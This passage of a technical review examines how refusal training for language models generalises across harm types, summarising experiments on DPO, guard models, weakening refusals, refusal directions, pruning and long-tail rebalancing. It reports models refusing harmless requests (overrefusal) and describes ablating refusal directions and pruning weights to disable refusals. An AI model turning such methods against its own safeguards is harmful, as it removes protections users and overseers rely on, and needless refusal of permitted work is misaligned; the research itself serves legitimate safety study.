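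With DPO, training on local harms alone worked best, even on global prompts, where 8.0% of answers were harmful, compared with 12.9% after training on both kinds together. The paper has no firm explanation for this, but the local examples may have been more varied or more demanding.

These figures depend on GPT-4 as the judge. Native speakers rated 25.6% of a sample of the supervised model's answers as harmful, while GPT-4 rated 11.2% as harmful. If GPT-4 misses local harms in particular, the figures would understate the damage from leaving those harms out of training.

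### Training on one type alone

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, come closer to the ideal by starting from a version of Mistral 7B that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse, and by fixing the training set at 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary and half about safety. Depending on the training set, the 500 safety examples covered many harm types, only harassment, or only illegal activities.

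The researchers repeated the experiment with four sets of ethical principles, which a larger model used to revise unsafe answers into safe ones. They tested the results on 240 HarmBench prompts. The table averages the share of harmful answers over the four sets of principles:

| Test category | No safety training | Many types | Harassment only | Illegal activities only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 98% | 10% | 39% | 9% |
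| Cybercrime | 89% | 12% | 32% | 15% |
| Harassment | 86% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| General harm | 96% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Illegal activities | 93% | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| Misinformation | 91% | 9% | 27% | 20% |

For two of the pairings, the researchers checked that the training data contained nothing from the test category. They used two other models to screen 700 harassment prompts for chemical or biological content, and removed the two prompts that were flagged. They screened 700 illegal-activity prompts for misinformation in the same way and found none. Borrowing was large but incomplete in both cases, at 67% for chemical and biological requests after training on harassment, and 86% for misinformation after training on illegal activities. The model trained only on harassment prompts still helped with nearly four in ten chemical and biological requests.

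Nobody screened the illegal activities data for chemical and biological content, so the 9% in the same row may not reflect perfect transfer from one harm type to the other. One of the paper's sample prompts for the chemical and biological category is a question about where to buy party drugs, which would fit just as well under illegal activities.

When all 500 safety examples came from one type, the model did no better on that type than it did with the mixture. The mixture was slightly ahead on both harassment and illegal activities, but the test had only 21 harassment prompts and 53 on illegal activities, so these small differences mean little. A large benefit from the extra examples would probably still have been visible. Developers may therefore be able to remove many examples of a head type without much loss, which is encouraging for stratified sampling, where they draw a set number from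 each type.

The reasons given in the safe answers also affected how well training on one harm type carried over to another. With principles based on consequences, the rate of harmful answers about misinformation rose from 5.2% for the mixture to 24.4% for training on illegal activities alone. With principles based on duties, it rose from 3.0% to 15.2%. Both versions of the training data contained refusals of the same kinds of request but with different reasons, so counting examples per harm type would not reveal this difference.

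This experiment removed every harm type but one from the training data, so it required more generalization than an ordinary tail type would. In the running example, a model could generalize to wildlife trafficking from fraud, smuggling, forgery and every other type in the data. Del Pinal and colleagues also didn't test benign requests that resemble harmful ones, so a model that refused anything faintly suspicious would have scored well.

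### The LEG hold-out test

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* presents LEG, a small guard model that also marks the words behind its decision. For the hold-out test, the researchers picked four harm types at random and removed all their training examples from WildGuardMix. They then compared the resulting model with one that had trained on everything. The scores are F1, which combines recall (the share of unsafe items that the model catches) with precision (the share of its alarms that are correct):

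| Harm type | Prompts, all types in training | Prompts, four types removed | Marked words, all types in training | Marked words, four types removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 47.7 | 40.4 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 76.8 | 74.1 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 | 69.9 | 67.3 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 |

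Harm types in WildGuardMix apply to unsafe prompts, so false alarms barely affect the scores for whole prompts. If precision is perfect, recall (the share of unsafe prompts detected) is $R = F_1/(2 - F_1)$, with $F_1$ as a fraction. Under that assumption, recall falls from 77% to 45% on copyright but only from 82% to 80% on fraud.

The copyright scores are consistent with a test of 31 prompts, of which the full model caught 24 and the other model 14. A difference of ten on the same prompts is unlikely to be due to the choice of prompts, but the paper doesn't report how much the result varies between training runs. The fraud and violence scores each changed by about the equivalent of one prompt.

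The number of examples removed can't explain why performance on copyright got worse. WildGuardMix has more than twice as many training prompts about false or misleading information as about copyright, yet removing the larger set made no difference.

A better explanation is that few other prompts in the data resemble the copyright prompts. After the removal, the model could still learn about misinformation from prompts about materially harmful misinformation, and about violence from prompts full of threats and abuse. WildGuardMix groups copyright under privacy, but a request for the full text of a novel has little in common with a request for someone's home address.

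Copyright requests also contain few words that sound dangerous. A request to print the first chapter of a book is harmless if the book is two hundred years old but may be an infringement if it came out last spring, and the two requests can be identical except for the title. LEG's scores for marking the right words support this explanation. Even with full training, it scored 47.7 on copyright prompts and at least 67 on every other harm type in WildGuardMix. Del Pinal and colleagues dropped copyright from their test because even the models trained on many harm types did badly on it, probably for lack of good copyright examples.

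A harm type can be hard to classify for reasons other than a lack of its own training examples. Social stereotypes and discrimination is the largest named type in WildGuardMix, yet LEG scores lowest on it with full training, at 77.4. Disagreement about where a stereotype begins is a more likely cause than a shortage of examples.

Four types are too few to support a general rule. If one of the four fails when its examples are removed, the 95% Wilson interval for the true share of types that would fail runs from about 5% to 70%. The experiment has two other weaknesses. Removing the four types shrank the training set, and the paper reports false alarms only for models trained on the full set. The version of LEG in this test wrongly flagged 5.6% of safe prompts on XSTest when trained on all of WildGuardMix. Without the same figure for the model trained on the reduced set, readers can't tell whether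 its perfect score on violence came with more false alarms.

A chat model might behave differently from LEG, which has only 86 million parameters and learned only to distinguish safe from unsafe prompts. A much larger chat model is more likely to have learned that a particular novel is recent, and could use that information after very few examples. It can also detect partway through an answer that it is reciting a novel, whereas LEG judges only the prompt. But because a chat model has also learned to be helpful, it may comply with a copyright request that it would correctly label as harmful if asked.

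### Weakening refusal in one domain

Researchers can also take a model that already refuses, weaken its refusals in one domain, and see what happens in the others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, did this with Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They weakened cybersecurity refusals in one version of each model. In another version, they weakened refusals in a domain called "safety", which draws on several general tests of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of test prompts refused in all seven domains:

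| Domain | Mistral, original | Mistral, cybersecurity weakened | Mistral, safety weakened | Qwen, original | Qwen, cybersecurity weakened | Qwen, safety weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
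| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |

Weakening refusals in one domain also weakened them in others, but unevenly, which suggests that the domains only partly share a refusal mechanism. Weakening cybersecurity refusals barely changed refusals for toxicity and bias but lowered Mistral's refusals in the safety domain by 30 points. Weakening safety refusals reduced refusals in other domains far more. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals fell by about 57 points, as much as its safety refusals did.

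This may be largely because the safety domain is broad. Its prompts come from tests that cover many kinds of harm, so weakening it is a broader change than the name suggests. Qwen also became less inclined to refuse in general, with false refusals on XSTest dropping from 51.5% to 10.5%.

When training also included refusals from the affected domains, Mistral's cybersecurity refusals recovered fully, to 69.5%, while bias refusals recovered only to 56.5% and safety refusals stayed low at 40.9%. Examples from a domain can therefore restore refusal there without restoring it everywhere. This is only indirect evidence about tail types, because losing a learned behaviour may work differently from never learning it. But the results are consistent with *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026), which finds that models have partly shared and partly separate signals for different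 harms.

### When a tail type needs its own examples

A tail type benefits most from training on better-covered types when its requests, or the answers to them, resemble theirs. One reason, according to *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024), is that harmful answers on different topics often share words such as "criminal" and stock openings like "Here's a plan". When the researchers trained models to stop giving a limited set of harmful answers, answers on unrelated harmful topics became unlikely too. In one unseen answer, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to about 0.00004. Harmless answers can also begin with "Here's a plan", so this transfer might lead to false refusals, although the paper reports that the model kept its harmless knowledge.

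By this reasoning, even a model trained without wildlife examples should refuse to help someone get ivory through customs without a permit, because the request is openly about evading the law, like many requests about fraud or smuggling. But whether a request to write an advert for a pet tortoise is harmful may depend on the species, the country and the paperwork, and fraud examples won't teach a model which tortoises are protected. In such cases wildlife trafficking is more like copyright, and the developer needs examples specific to it. These should include legal sales that the model should help with, or the model may learn to refuse any request about selling tortoises.

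A familiar harm in an unfamiliar form can also require new examples. Zong and colleagues tuned LLaVA on text-only safety data. The model stopped answering AdvBench's written instructions, but it still answered 56.6% of prompts with harmful images, down from 72.6%. Training on VLGuard's images lowered that rate to 0.2%. So refusal carried over to a harm type missing from training much better than from text to images.

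Refusal training on one form of request can also improve refusal of another form without the reverse being true. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers models that answer questions about an image and locate things in it. Training on refusals of harmful questions barely affected how the models handled harmful requests to locate something. Training on refusals of location requests improved refusal for both forms, but it also led to more false refusals of harmless questions, with a rate of 55.0% on MOSSBench, a test for overrefusal with images. For wildlife trafficking, this suggests checking whether a model that refuses to explain how to smuggle ivory will also refuse to fill in a false customs form.

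It is still unknown how many examples a type like copyright needs, because these experiments compare training with and without a type's examples, or training on one type and on many. None of them tests an increase from 50 to 500 examples, which is the step that matters most to a developer with 50 wildlife examples. The first few dozen might teach the model nearly everything it can't learn from the other types, or it might need a separate example for almost every protected species.

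## Evidence from model internals on whether refusal is shared

A model that refuses requests about both fraud and ivory smuggling may use the same internal mechanism for both, or two separate mechanisms that produce similar refusals. Researchers can investigate this by changing the model's internals and observing which behaviours change.

### Weights, activations and directions

A language model contains billions of parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterward. As the model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called activations, which vary with the prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, which several of these studies use, each list has 3,584 numbers.

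A direction is a pattern of change in that list. To find one for refusal, researchers record the activations for prompts that the model should refuse and for harmless prompts, average each group, and subtract:

$$r = \bar h_{\text{refuse}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

They then scale $r$ to length 1 and use it for steering and ablation. Steering replaces the activations $h$ with $h + \alpha r$, which pushes the model towards refusal with strength $\alpha$. Ablation replaces them with $h - (h \cdot r)\,r$, which removes the part of $h$ along $r$. If ablation stops a model from refusing, the model needed that direction to refuse. Researchers usually measure how similar two directions are by their cosine, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

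### Pruning the weights that produce harmful text

Pruning a weight means setting it to zero. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, used pruning to test whether harmful answers on different topics depend on the same weights. They took harmful answers from jailbroken versions of three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B) and gave every weight $w$ a score:

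$$I(w) = w \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss on a harmful answer, which is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. Setting $w$ to zero changes $L$ by roughly $-I(w)$, so a strongly negative score marks a weight that helps the model write the harmful answer. The researchers pruned the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. This removed about 0.0005% of all weights, or 40,000 in a model with 8 billion.

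For the transfer test, they chose which weights to prune using examples of one harm type and measured harmful output on another. The five types were adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. Some requests belong to two types, such as one for malware that steals personal data, so they removed these and checked the remaining prompts by hand. Pruning for one type substantially reduced harmful output for almost all the others. For example, pruning weights chosen using malware examples also made the models worse at writing hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

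Pruning weights selected using harmful examples of all kinds lowered a harmfulness score by 92% to 97% and reduced accuracy on trivia questions by at most ten percentage points. The tests disabled refusal and started the model's answer with a harmful opening, so the drop was not simply due to more refusals. Pruning random weights of the same number and size had almost no effect. Pruning the next-ranked weights also reduced harm, though by less, so the selected weights are important for harmful answers but are not the whole mechanism.

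However, writing harmful text is a different ability from refusing to write it. Orgad and colleagues also located the weights most important for refusal, and these barely overlapped with the weights for producing harmful text. Damaging either ability left the other largely intact. The transfer result is therefore evidence that a model uses shared weights to produce different kinds of harmful text, but only indirect evidence that it uses a shared mechanism to refuse them. The result fits the finding in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* that training a model not to give some harmful answers makes unrelated harmful answers unlikely too.

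Pruning also changed how the models handled harmless requests. The researchers asked the models benign questions about financial advice, a subject on which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama's refusal rate on these questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still refused no more than 1.4%, but the 14B model apologised in 73.0% of its responses and the 32B model in 45.9%, usually before answering. Neither had apologised before pruning. An intervention aimed only at harmful text can therefore cause severe overrefusal in one model and little more than unnecessary apologies in another.

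### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) started from the 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction controls refusal. They computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories of prompts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, using 32 prompts that a model should refuse and 32 harmless ones per category. Some categories cover harmful requests, such as those for hate speech or help with crimes. Others cover requests that a model should decline for different reasons, such as being incomplete or asking for something the model cannot do.

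The directions differ, but much less between kinds of harm than between harm and other reasons to refuse. In Gemma, the directions for the four groups of SORRY-Bench prompts (hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice) have cosines of 0.73 to 0.92 with one another, but only 0.38 to 0.47 with the direction for incomplete requests. Directions computed from different samples of the same group have a cosine of about 0.98, so the differences between groups are not just noise. However, the researchers compared all these groups with the same pool of harmless prompts, which makes their directions look somewhat more alike. The groups are also broad. "Crime" combines 19 of SORRY-Bench's harm types, so the results do not show whether fraud and wildlife trafficking have different directions.

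Steering along any of the directions made the models refuse more harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. The table gives the percentage of harmful and of harmless prompts that Gemma refused at three strengths:

| Direction | Strength 10, harmful / harmless | Strength 30, harmful / harmless | Strength 60, harmful / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 94 / 22 | 98 / 65 | 100 / 100 |
| Crime | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 |
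| Professional advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 |
| Treating the model as human | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 |
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 |

Raising the steering strength for the crime direction from 10 to 30 increased correct refusals by 3 percentage points and false refusals by 44. Correct refusals had little room to rise, which makes the tradeoff look worse than it might be elsewhere. The comparison with no steering is less clear, because the researchers chose test prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each group, yet weak steering left false refusals well below 50%.

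Steering is also less selective than training. It adds the same vector to the model's activations on every prompt, so it will probably cause refusals of harmless requests too. Training can teach a model to respond differently to a smuggler and a conservation worker. The steering results therefore show that the different directions all lead to refusal, but they don't predict how many false refusals 500 new wildlife examples would cause.

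Ablation gives better evidence that refusal is shared across harms. Removing one general safety direction from Gemma cut its refusal rate from 100% to 0% on crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics, and to 6% on professional advice. Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of the time on the four categories where the reason for refusal is something other than harm. Refusals of different harms therefore depend on something in common, and other refusals depend on it less.

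Joad and colleagues also found that directions built from a single category transferred poorly, which might seem to point the other way. The hate speech direction stopped only 0.4% of Gemma's refusals, or about one in 227. But the test prompts included hate speech, so the direction hardly worked even on its own category. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers selected prompts. Two directions built from the same dataset, WildGuardMix, stopped 1.8% and 75.8% of Gemma's refusals. Directions built from a mixture of all eleven categories did better than most single-category ones, stopping 35% to 46% of refusals on average, depending on the model. (The paper's summary gives 70% to 87%, but those figures match the best results from several ways of choosing prompts.)

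*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) reports that one direction was enough to switch safety refusals on or off in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and that several different directions worked about equally well. Two harm types can therefore have different directions and still share a refusal mechanism. Even five directions together did not reliably control refusal when the model was instructed to refuse every request, including harmless ones.

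### A shared core and specialised features

To find out what the eleven directions had in common, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as requests for malware. For each category, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Nearly 900 of the top 1,000 were the same in all eleven categories. The researchers describe these as a shared core, supplemented by features for particular subjects or styles of refusal.

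That count probably overstates the overlap. A sparse autoencoder of this kind for Gemma has only about 90 features active at a time, so a list of 1,000 may include many that are almost never active in any category. Steering with just the top ten features for a category also raised correct and false refusals together, which is stronger evidence for a shared core.

The specialised features seem to affect how a model refuses. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compared Gemma's refusals of harmful requests, such as how to make weapons, with its refusals to reveal its own instructions. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75° apart. Disabling 250 features linked to harmful content reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, but refusals to reveal instructions stayed at 100%. Disabling 250 features linked to the model itself reduced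 refusals to reveal instructions to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests.

The model's answers weaken this apparent evidence for two separate mechanisms. After the second change, the model mostly swapped formal refusals for vaguer deflections and still revealed little. Adding the harmful-content direction to questions about the model's instructions also changed the style of its answers. The model kept refusing but used words about danger and illegality four times as often. Each test of these two categories also used only 10 to 20 prompts.

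In the same study, researchers artificially activated the harmful-content features on 50 harmless questions, and Gemma refused eight of them. One refusal described learning Spanish as "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

Sharing may also be stronger in one direction than in the other. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions that a model cannot answer. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on matching topics. A set might ask for a real private person's phone number, which the model should refuse to give, and a fictional person's, which it cannot know. The other two prompts were similar versions of these that the model could answer. Matching the prompts this way makes it less likely that differences in topic or wording explain the results.

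Across six models, the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were most alike. Son and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the activations. Those trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but those trained on knowledge refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that a model computes the decision to refuse first and the reason for it in later layers. If transfer between harm types is similarly uneven, fraud examples might help with wildlife trafficking more than wildlife trafficking examples help with fraud, or the reverse, but nobody has run this test on pairs of harm types.

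### Consequences for rebalancing

A simple model shows how a shared mechanism can both help a tail type and harm its benign neighbours. Suppose that a model refuses a request $x$ of harm type $k$ when

$$s(x) + t_k(x) > 1,$$

where $s$ is a general sense that the request is suspicious and $t_k$ is evidence specific to that type. At first the model has learned nothing specific about wildlife, so $t_k$ is zero. A request for help getting ivory through customs has $s = 0.8$, and a conservation worker's question about an advert for a shark jaw has $s = 0.7$. The model answers both.

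If the developer adds fraud refusals that raise $s$ by 0.4 for anything that sounds like illegal trade, the model refuses the smuggler (1.2) without any new wildlife examples. It also wrongly refuses the conservation worker (1.1). If the developer instead adds wildlife refusals with contrast data, the model might learn a $t_k$ of 0.4 for dodging permits and −0.2 for checking whether a sale is legal. The scores are then 1.2 and 0.5, so the model correctly refuses the smuggler and helps the conservation worker. These numbers are invented, and a real model doesn't follow such a simple formula.

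On this account, a tail type's own examples only need to teach the model which requests to refuse, not how to refuse. That would explain why the LEG guard model didn't need examples of fraud but did need examples of copyright violations, which few other harm types resemble. It also means that a developer who adds refusals for wildlife trafficking should check for false refusals on fraud and other subjects as well as wildlife.

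The evidence on false refusals does not fit this account perfectly. Joad and colleagues computed a direction that separates the harmless prompts Gemma refused from those it answered, and its cosine with the main refusal direction was only about 0.10. If false refusals were just correct refusals extended to harmless prompts, one might expect the two directions to be more alike. But the main direction comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it may mostly reflect harmful content, which falsely refused prompts lack. Studies of the gradients that refusal examples produce in training provide more direct evidence on how the two kinds of refusal are related.

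### What finished models cannot reveal about training data

These experiments can show that a finished model uses shared weights or directions, but not which training examples produced them. The sharing could come from many fraud refusals in the training data, from a stock apology used for every harm type, or from pretraining. Orgad and colleagues found signs of refusal even in the pretrained Qwen models, possibly because the pretraining data included examples of refusal. Khindkar and Povarova say the mix of training data might explain why their harmful-content direction had stronger effects than their other direction, but they did not test this.

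Orgad and colleagues came slightly closer by comparing versions of OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in training. With refusal disabled, pruning reduced harmful output by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and by 94.1% after DPO, with the same limit on accuracy loss. Preference training may therefore have made harmful output easier to separate from ordinary abilities. But the data, the training method and the total amount of training all changed between the two versions, and the researchers call for a more controlled study. The result also does not show whether harm types became easier to separate from one another.

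Son and colleagues had more control because they gave three models the same further training in both knowledge and safety refusals. The two directions remained similar, with cosines of 0.71 to 0.79 before this training and 0.70 to 0.75 after it. Teaching safety refusals before knowledge refusals substantially reduced general ability, while the opposite order preserved it.

None of these studies varied the number of examples for a harm type. The ideal experiment would train models on different numbers of wildlife refusals and compare their internals. If the extra examples mainly improved the model's ability to distinguish illegal wildlife sales from legal ones, varied examples and contrast data would probably help more than repeating the same refusals. If the examples mainly strengthened a direction shared with fraud, the developer could expect fewer unsafe answers about wildlife but more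 false refusals on both subjects.

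## What long-tail learning predicts for refusal

Long-tail learning is the study of how to train a classifier when a few classes have most of the examples. Most of the research has used photographs. One standard test, iNaturalist 2018, has 437,513 training images of 8,142 species, and the most photographed species has 500 times as many images as the least photographed.

Researchers in long-tail learning usually judge a method by its balanced error, which is the average of the error rates of all classes, weighted equally, and they have developed several ways to lower it. A developer with 5,000 refusal examples for fraud and 50 for wildlife trafficking could try any of them, but the formulas also predict more false refusals.

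### Resampling

Resampling changes how often the model sees each class during training. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, put the common versions into one formula. If class $j$ has $n_j$ examples, the probability that the next training example comes from that class is

$$p_j = \frac{n_j^{\,q}}{\sum_i n_i^{\,q}}.$$

Setting $q = 1$ gives every example the same chance of being drawn, which preserves the imbalance, while $q = 0$ gives every class the same chance. Setting $q = 1/2$ is a compromise that researchers were using by 2013 to train numerical representations of words. If the developer applied the formula to the fraud and wildlife refusals alone, wildlife would supply one refusal in 101 with $q = 1$, one in 11 with $q = 1/2$, and half of them with $q = 0$. With $q = 0$, the model would see each wildlife prompt 100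 times as often as each fraud prompt, and might memorise the 50 wildlife prompts instead of learning what they have in common.

Kang and colleagues compared these settings on ImageNet-LT, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes and between 5 and 1,280 training images per class. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly:

| Training method | Classes with over 100 images | 20 to 100 images | Under 20 images | All classes |
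|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sampling ($q = 1$) | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Square-root sampling ($q = 1/2$) | 64.3 | 41.2 | 17.0 | 46.8 |
| Equal sampling ($q = 0$) | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Gradual shift from natural to equal | 61.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 47.2 |
| Natural sampling, then a new final layer with equal sampling | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

Equal sampling doubled accuracy on the rarest classes and lowered it by about four points on the most common ones. Square-root sampling did better than equal sampling in all three groups, so stronger rebalancing does not always improve accuracy, even on the rarest classes.

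### Retraining only the final layer

The best method in the table trains the network in two stages. First, the whole network learns from the unbalanced data. Then the researchers freeze everything except the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into scores for each class, and retrain that layer while sampling each class equally. Retraining the whole network in the second stage gave a lower overall accuracy, 46.3%. Kang and colleagues conclude that imbalance may do little harm to the features. Most of the damage comes from the final layer, which sets the boundaries between classes in favour of the common ones.

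A model that already refuses fraud requests well may therefore need only a small adjustment to refuse wildlife requests too. A guard model is the closest match to the image experiments because it can have a final layer that outputs "safe" or "unsafe", while a chat model has no separate layer for refusing. However, a new final layer can only use distinctions that the features already contain, so retraining it won't help if the features don't distinguish a protected tortoise from a common one.

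### Reweighting

Reweighting multiplies the loss on some examples without changing their order. By the early 1950s, statisticians were using such weights to make a sample from one population represent another. In classification, the traditional weight is $1/n_j$, the inverse of class $j$'s frequency, which would make each wildlife refusal count 100 times as much as each fraud refusal.

Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, argue that this overstates the difference, because examples in a large class increasingly repeat one another. They suppose that each class has $N$ distinct prototypes and that a new example adds something only if earlier ones have not covered it. With $\beta = (N-1)/N$, the effective number of examples and the resulting weight are

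$$E_n = 1 + \beta + \dots + \beta^{n-1} = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}, \qquad w_n = \frac{1}{E_n} = \frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^n}.$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives every example the same weight, and as $\beta$ approaches 1 the weights approach inverse frequency. With $\beta = 0.999$, which corresponds to 1,000 prototypes, the effective number is 48.8 for the 50 wildlife examples and 993.3 for the 5,000 fraud examples. Each wildlife example therefore counts about 20.4 times as much as each fraud example, instead of 100 times. The formula uses only the number of examples, so it doesn't account for their variety.

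The best combination of class-balanced weights and loss function reduced the error rate from 29.6% to 25.4% on a version of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) with 100 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest. On iNaturalist 2018, the error rate fell from 42.9% to 38.9%, although part of that gain may come from the focal loss, which the researchers also used. Heavy weights could also increase errors. On a version of CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrower classes, with an imbalance of 200 to 1, setting $\beta$ to 0.9999 raised the error rate from 65.2% to 74.5%.

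The focal loss ignores class sizes and gives more weight to examples that the model finds hard. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for networks that search a picture for objects and have to examine a vast number of easy patches of background. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the loss is

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p.$$

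With $\gamma = 2$, the focal loss keeps 1% of the ordinary loss on an example whose correct label the model gives a probability of 90%, and 81% when that probability is 10%. RetinaNet, the detector trained with this loss, outperformed all earlier detectors, but the focal loss helps much less with long-tailed classes. On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance of 100 to 1, it left the error rate at 29.6%.

The focal loss gives more weight to any training prompt that the model handles badly. This is useful for refusal because those prompts can include benign prompts that resemble harmful ones and that the model tends to refuse, so the loss doesn't push the model only towards refusal. But it also gives more weight to mislabelled prompts, which could be a problem for harm types where annotators disagree about what counts as harmful.

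### Larger margins for rare classes

A classifier's margin on an example is the gap between its score for the correct label and its highest score for a wrong one. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, start from a theoretical limit on test error that shrinks as a class gains examples or a wider margin. For two classes with margins $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, the main part of the limit is proportional to

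$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}}.$$

Moving the boundary between the classes widens one margin by as much as it narrows the other, so the sum of the margins is fixed. The expression is then smallest when each margin is proportional to $n_j^{-1/4}$. A class with a hundredth of the examples should therefore have a margin about 3.2 times as wide. The paper's LDAM loss enforces this by subtracting $\Delta_j = C/n_j^{1/4}$ from the correct label's score during training, where $C$ is a constant chosen by the developer. To achieve the same loss, the model then has to score the correct label above the others by a wider gap.

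Cao and colleagues also tried deferred reweighting, in which the network trains normally at first and the class weights apply only in the last stage. On iNaturalist 2018, the error rate with ordinary training was 42.9%. Wider margins alone reduced it to 35.4%, deferred reweighting alone to 36.3%, and the two together to 32.0%. Like Kang and colleagues, they found that ordinary training produced better features than training on rebalanced data from the start.

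One of their experiments is closer to refusal because it uses text and has only two labels. They took film reviews from the website IMDB, removed 90% of the negative ones from the training set, and trained a small network to tell positive reviews from negative ones:

| Method | Error on negative reviews (rare in training) | Error on positive reviews (common in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 2.9% |
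| Resampling | 45.9% | 7.1% |
| Reweighting | 42.1% | 5.2% |
| LDAM with deferred reweighting | 30.8% | 4.9% |

If negative reviews stand for harmful requests and positive reviews for harmless ones, misclassifying a negative review corresponds to unsafe compliance and misclassifying a positive one to false refusal. Every remedy greatly reduced errors on the rare label but increased them on the common one. The size of this tradeoff varied, and LDAM with deferred reweighting had lower error rates than resampling on both labels.

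### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment corrects the model's scores, or logits, for how common each label was in training. By Bayes' rule, the probability of label $y$ given input $x$ is proportional to $P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$. Dividing by $P(y)$ removes the advantage that a label gets merely from being common. On the logarithmic scale of the scores, the division becomes a subtraction, so the model picks the label with the highest value of

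$$f_y(x) - \tau \log \pi_y,$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the score, $\pi_y$ is the label's share of the training data and $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction, with 1 as the standard value. A developer can apply this to a finished model, or build the same offset into the training loss. With two labels, as *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out, it amounts to moving the decision threshold, which researchers have done since at least the 1990s.

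*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to large image classifiers. On iNaturalist 2018, adjusting the model after training lowered the balanced error from 38.7% to 34.0%, and adjusting the training loss lowered it to 33.6%. Unlike the LDAM loss, logit adjustment gives the lowest possible balanced error if the model's probabilities are accurate. Newer methods build on it, including *OSDTW* (2026), which improved on strong baselines by about one percentage point on two long-tailed image datasets.

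The method needs accurate probabilities, but neural networks are often overconfident. It also assumes that the training examples of a class resemble the ones the model will see in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions this assumption for tail classes, which have too few examples to represent everything the model will meet. If all 50 wildlife refusals are about ivory and users ask about live parrots, correcting for the number of examples doesn't add any about parrots.

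Combining remedies can also overcorrect. In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), a model with logit adjustment correctly classified 62.4% of images from the most common CIFAR-100 classes. Adding equal sampling lowered that figure to 48.7% and reduced overall accuracy from 47.2% to 45.0%.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, looks for the model whose worst group does best:

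$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $P_g$ for the examples in group $g$ and $\ell$ for the loss. In practice, the training procedure keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high, so developers don't have to work out the group weights from the number of examples.

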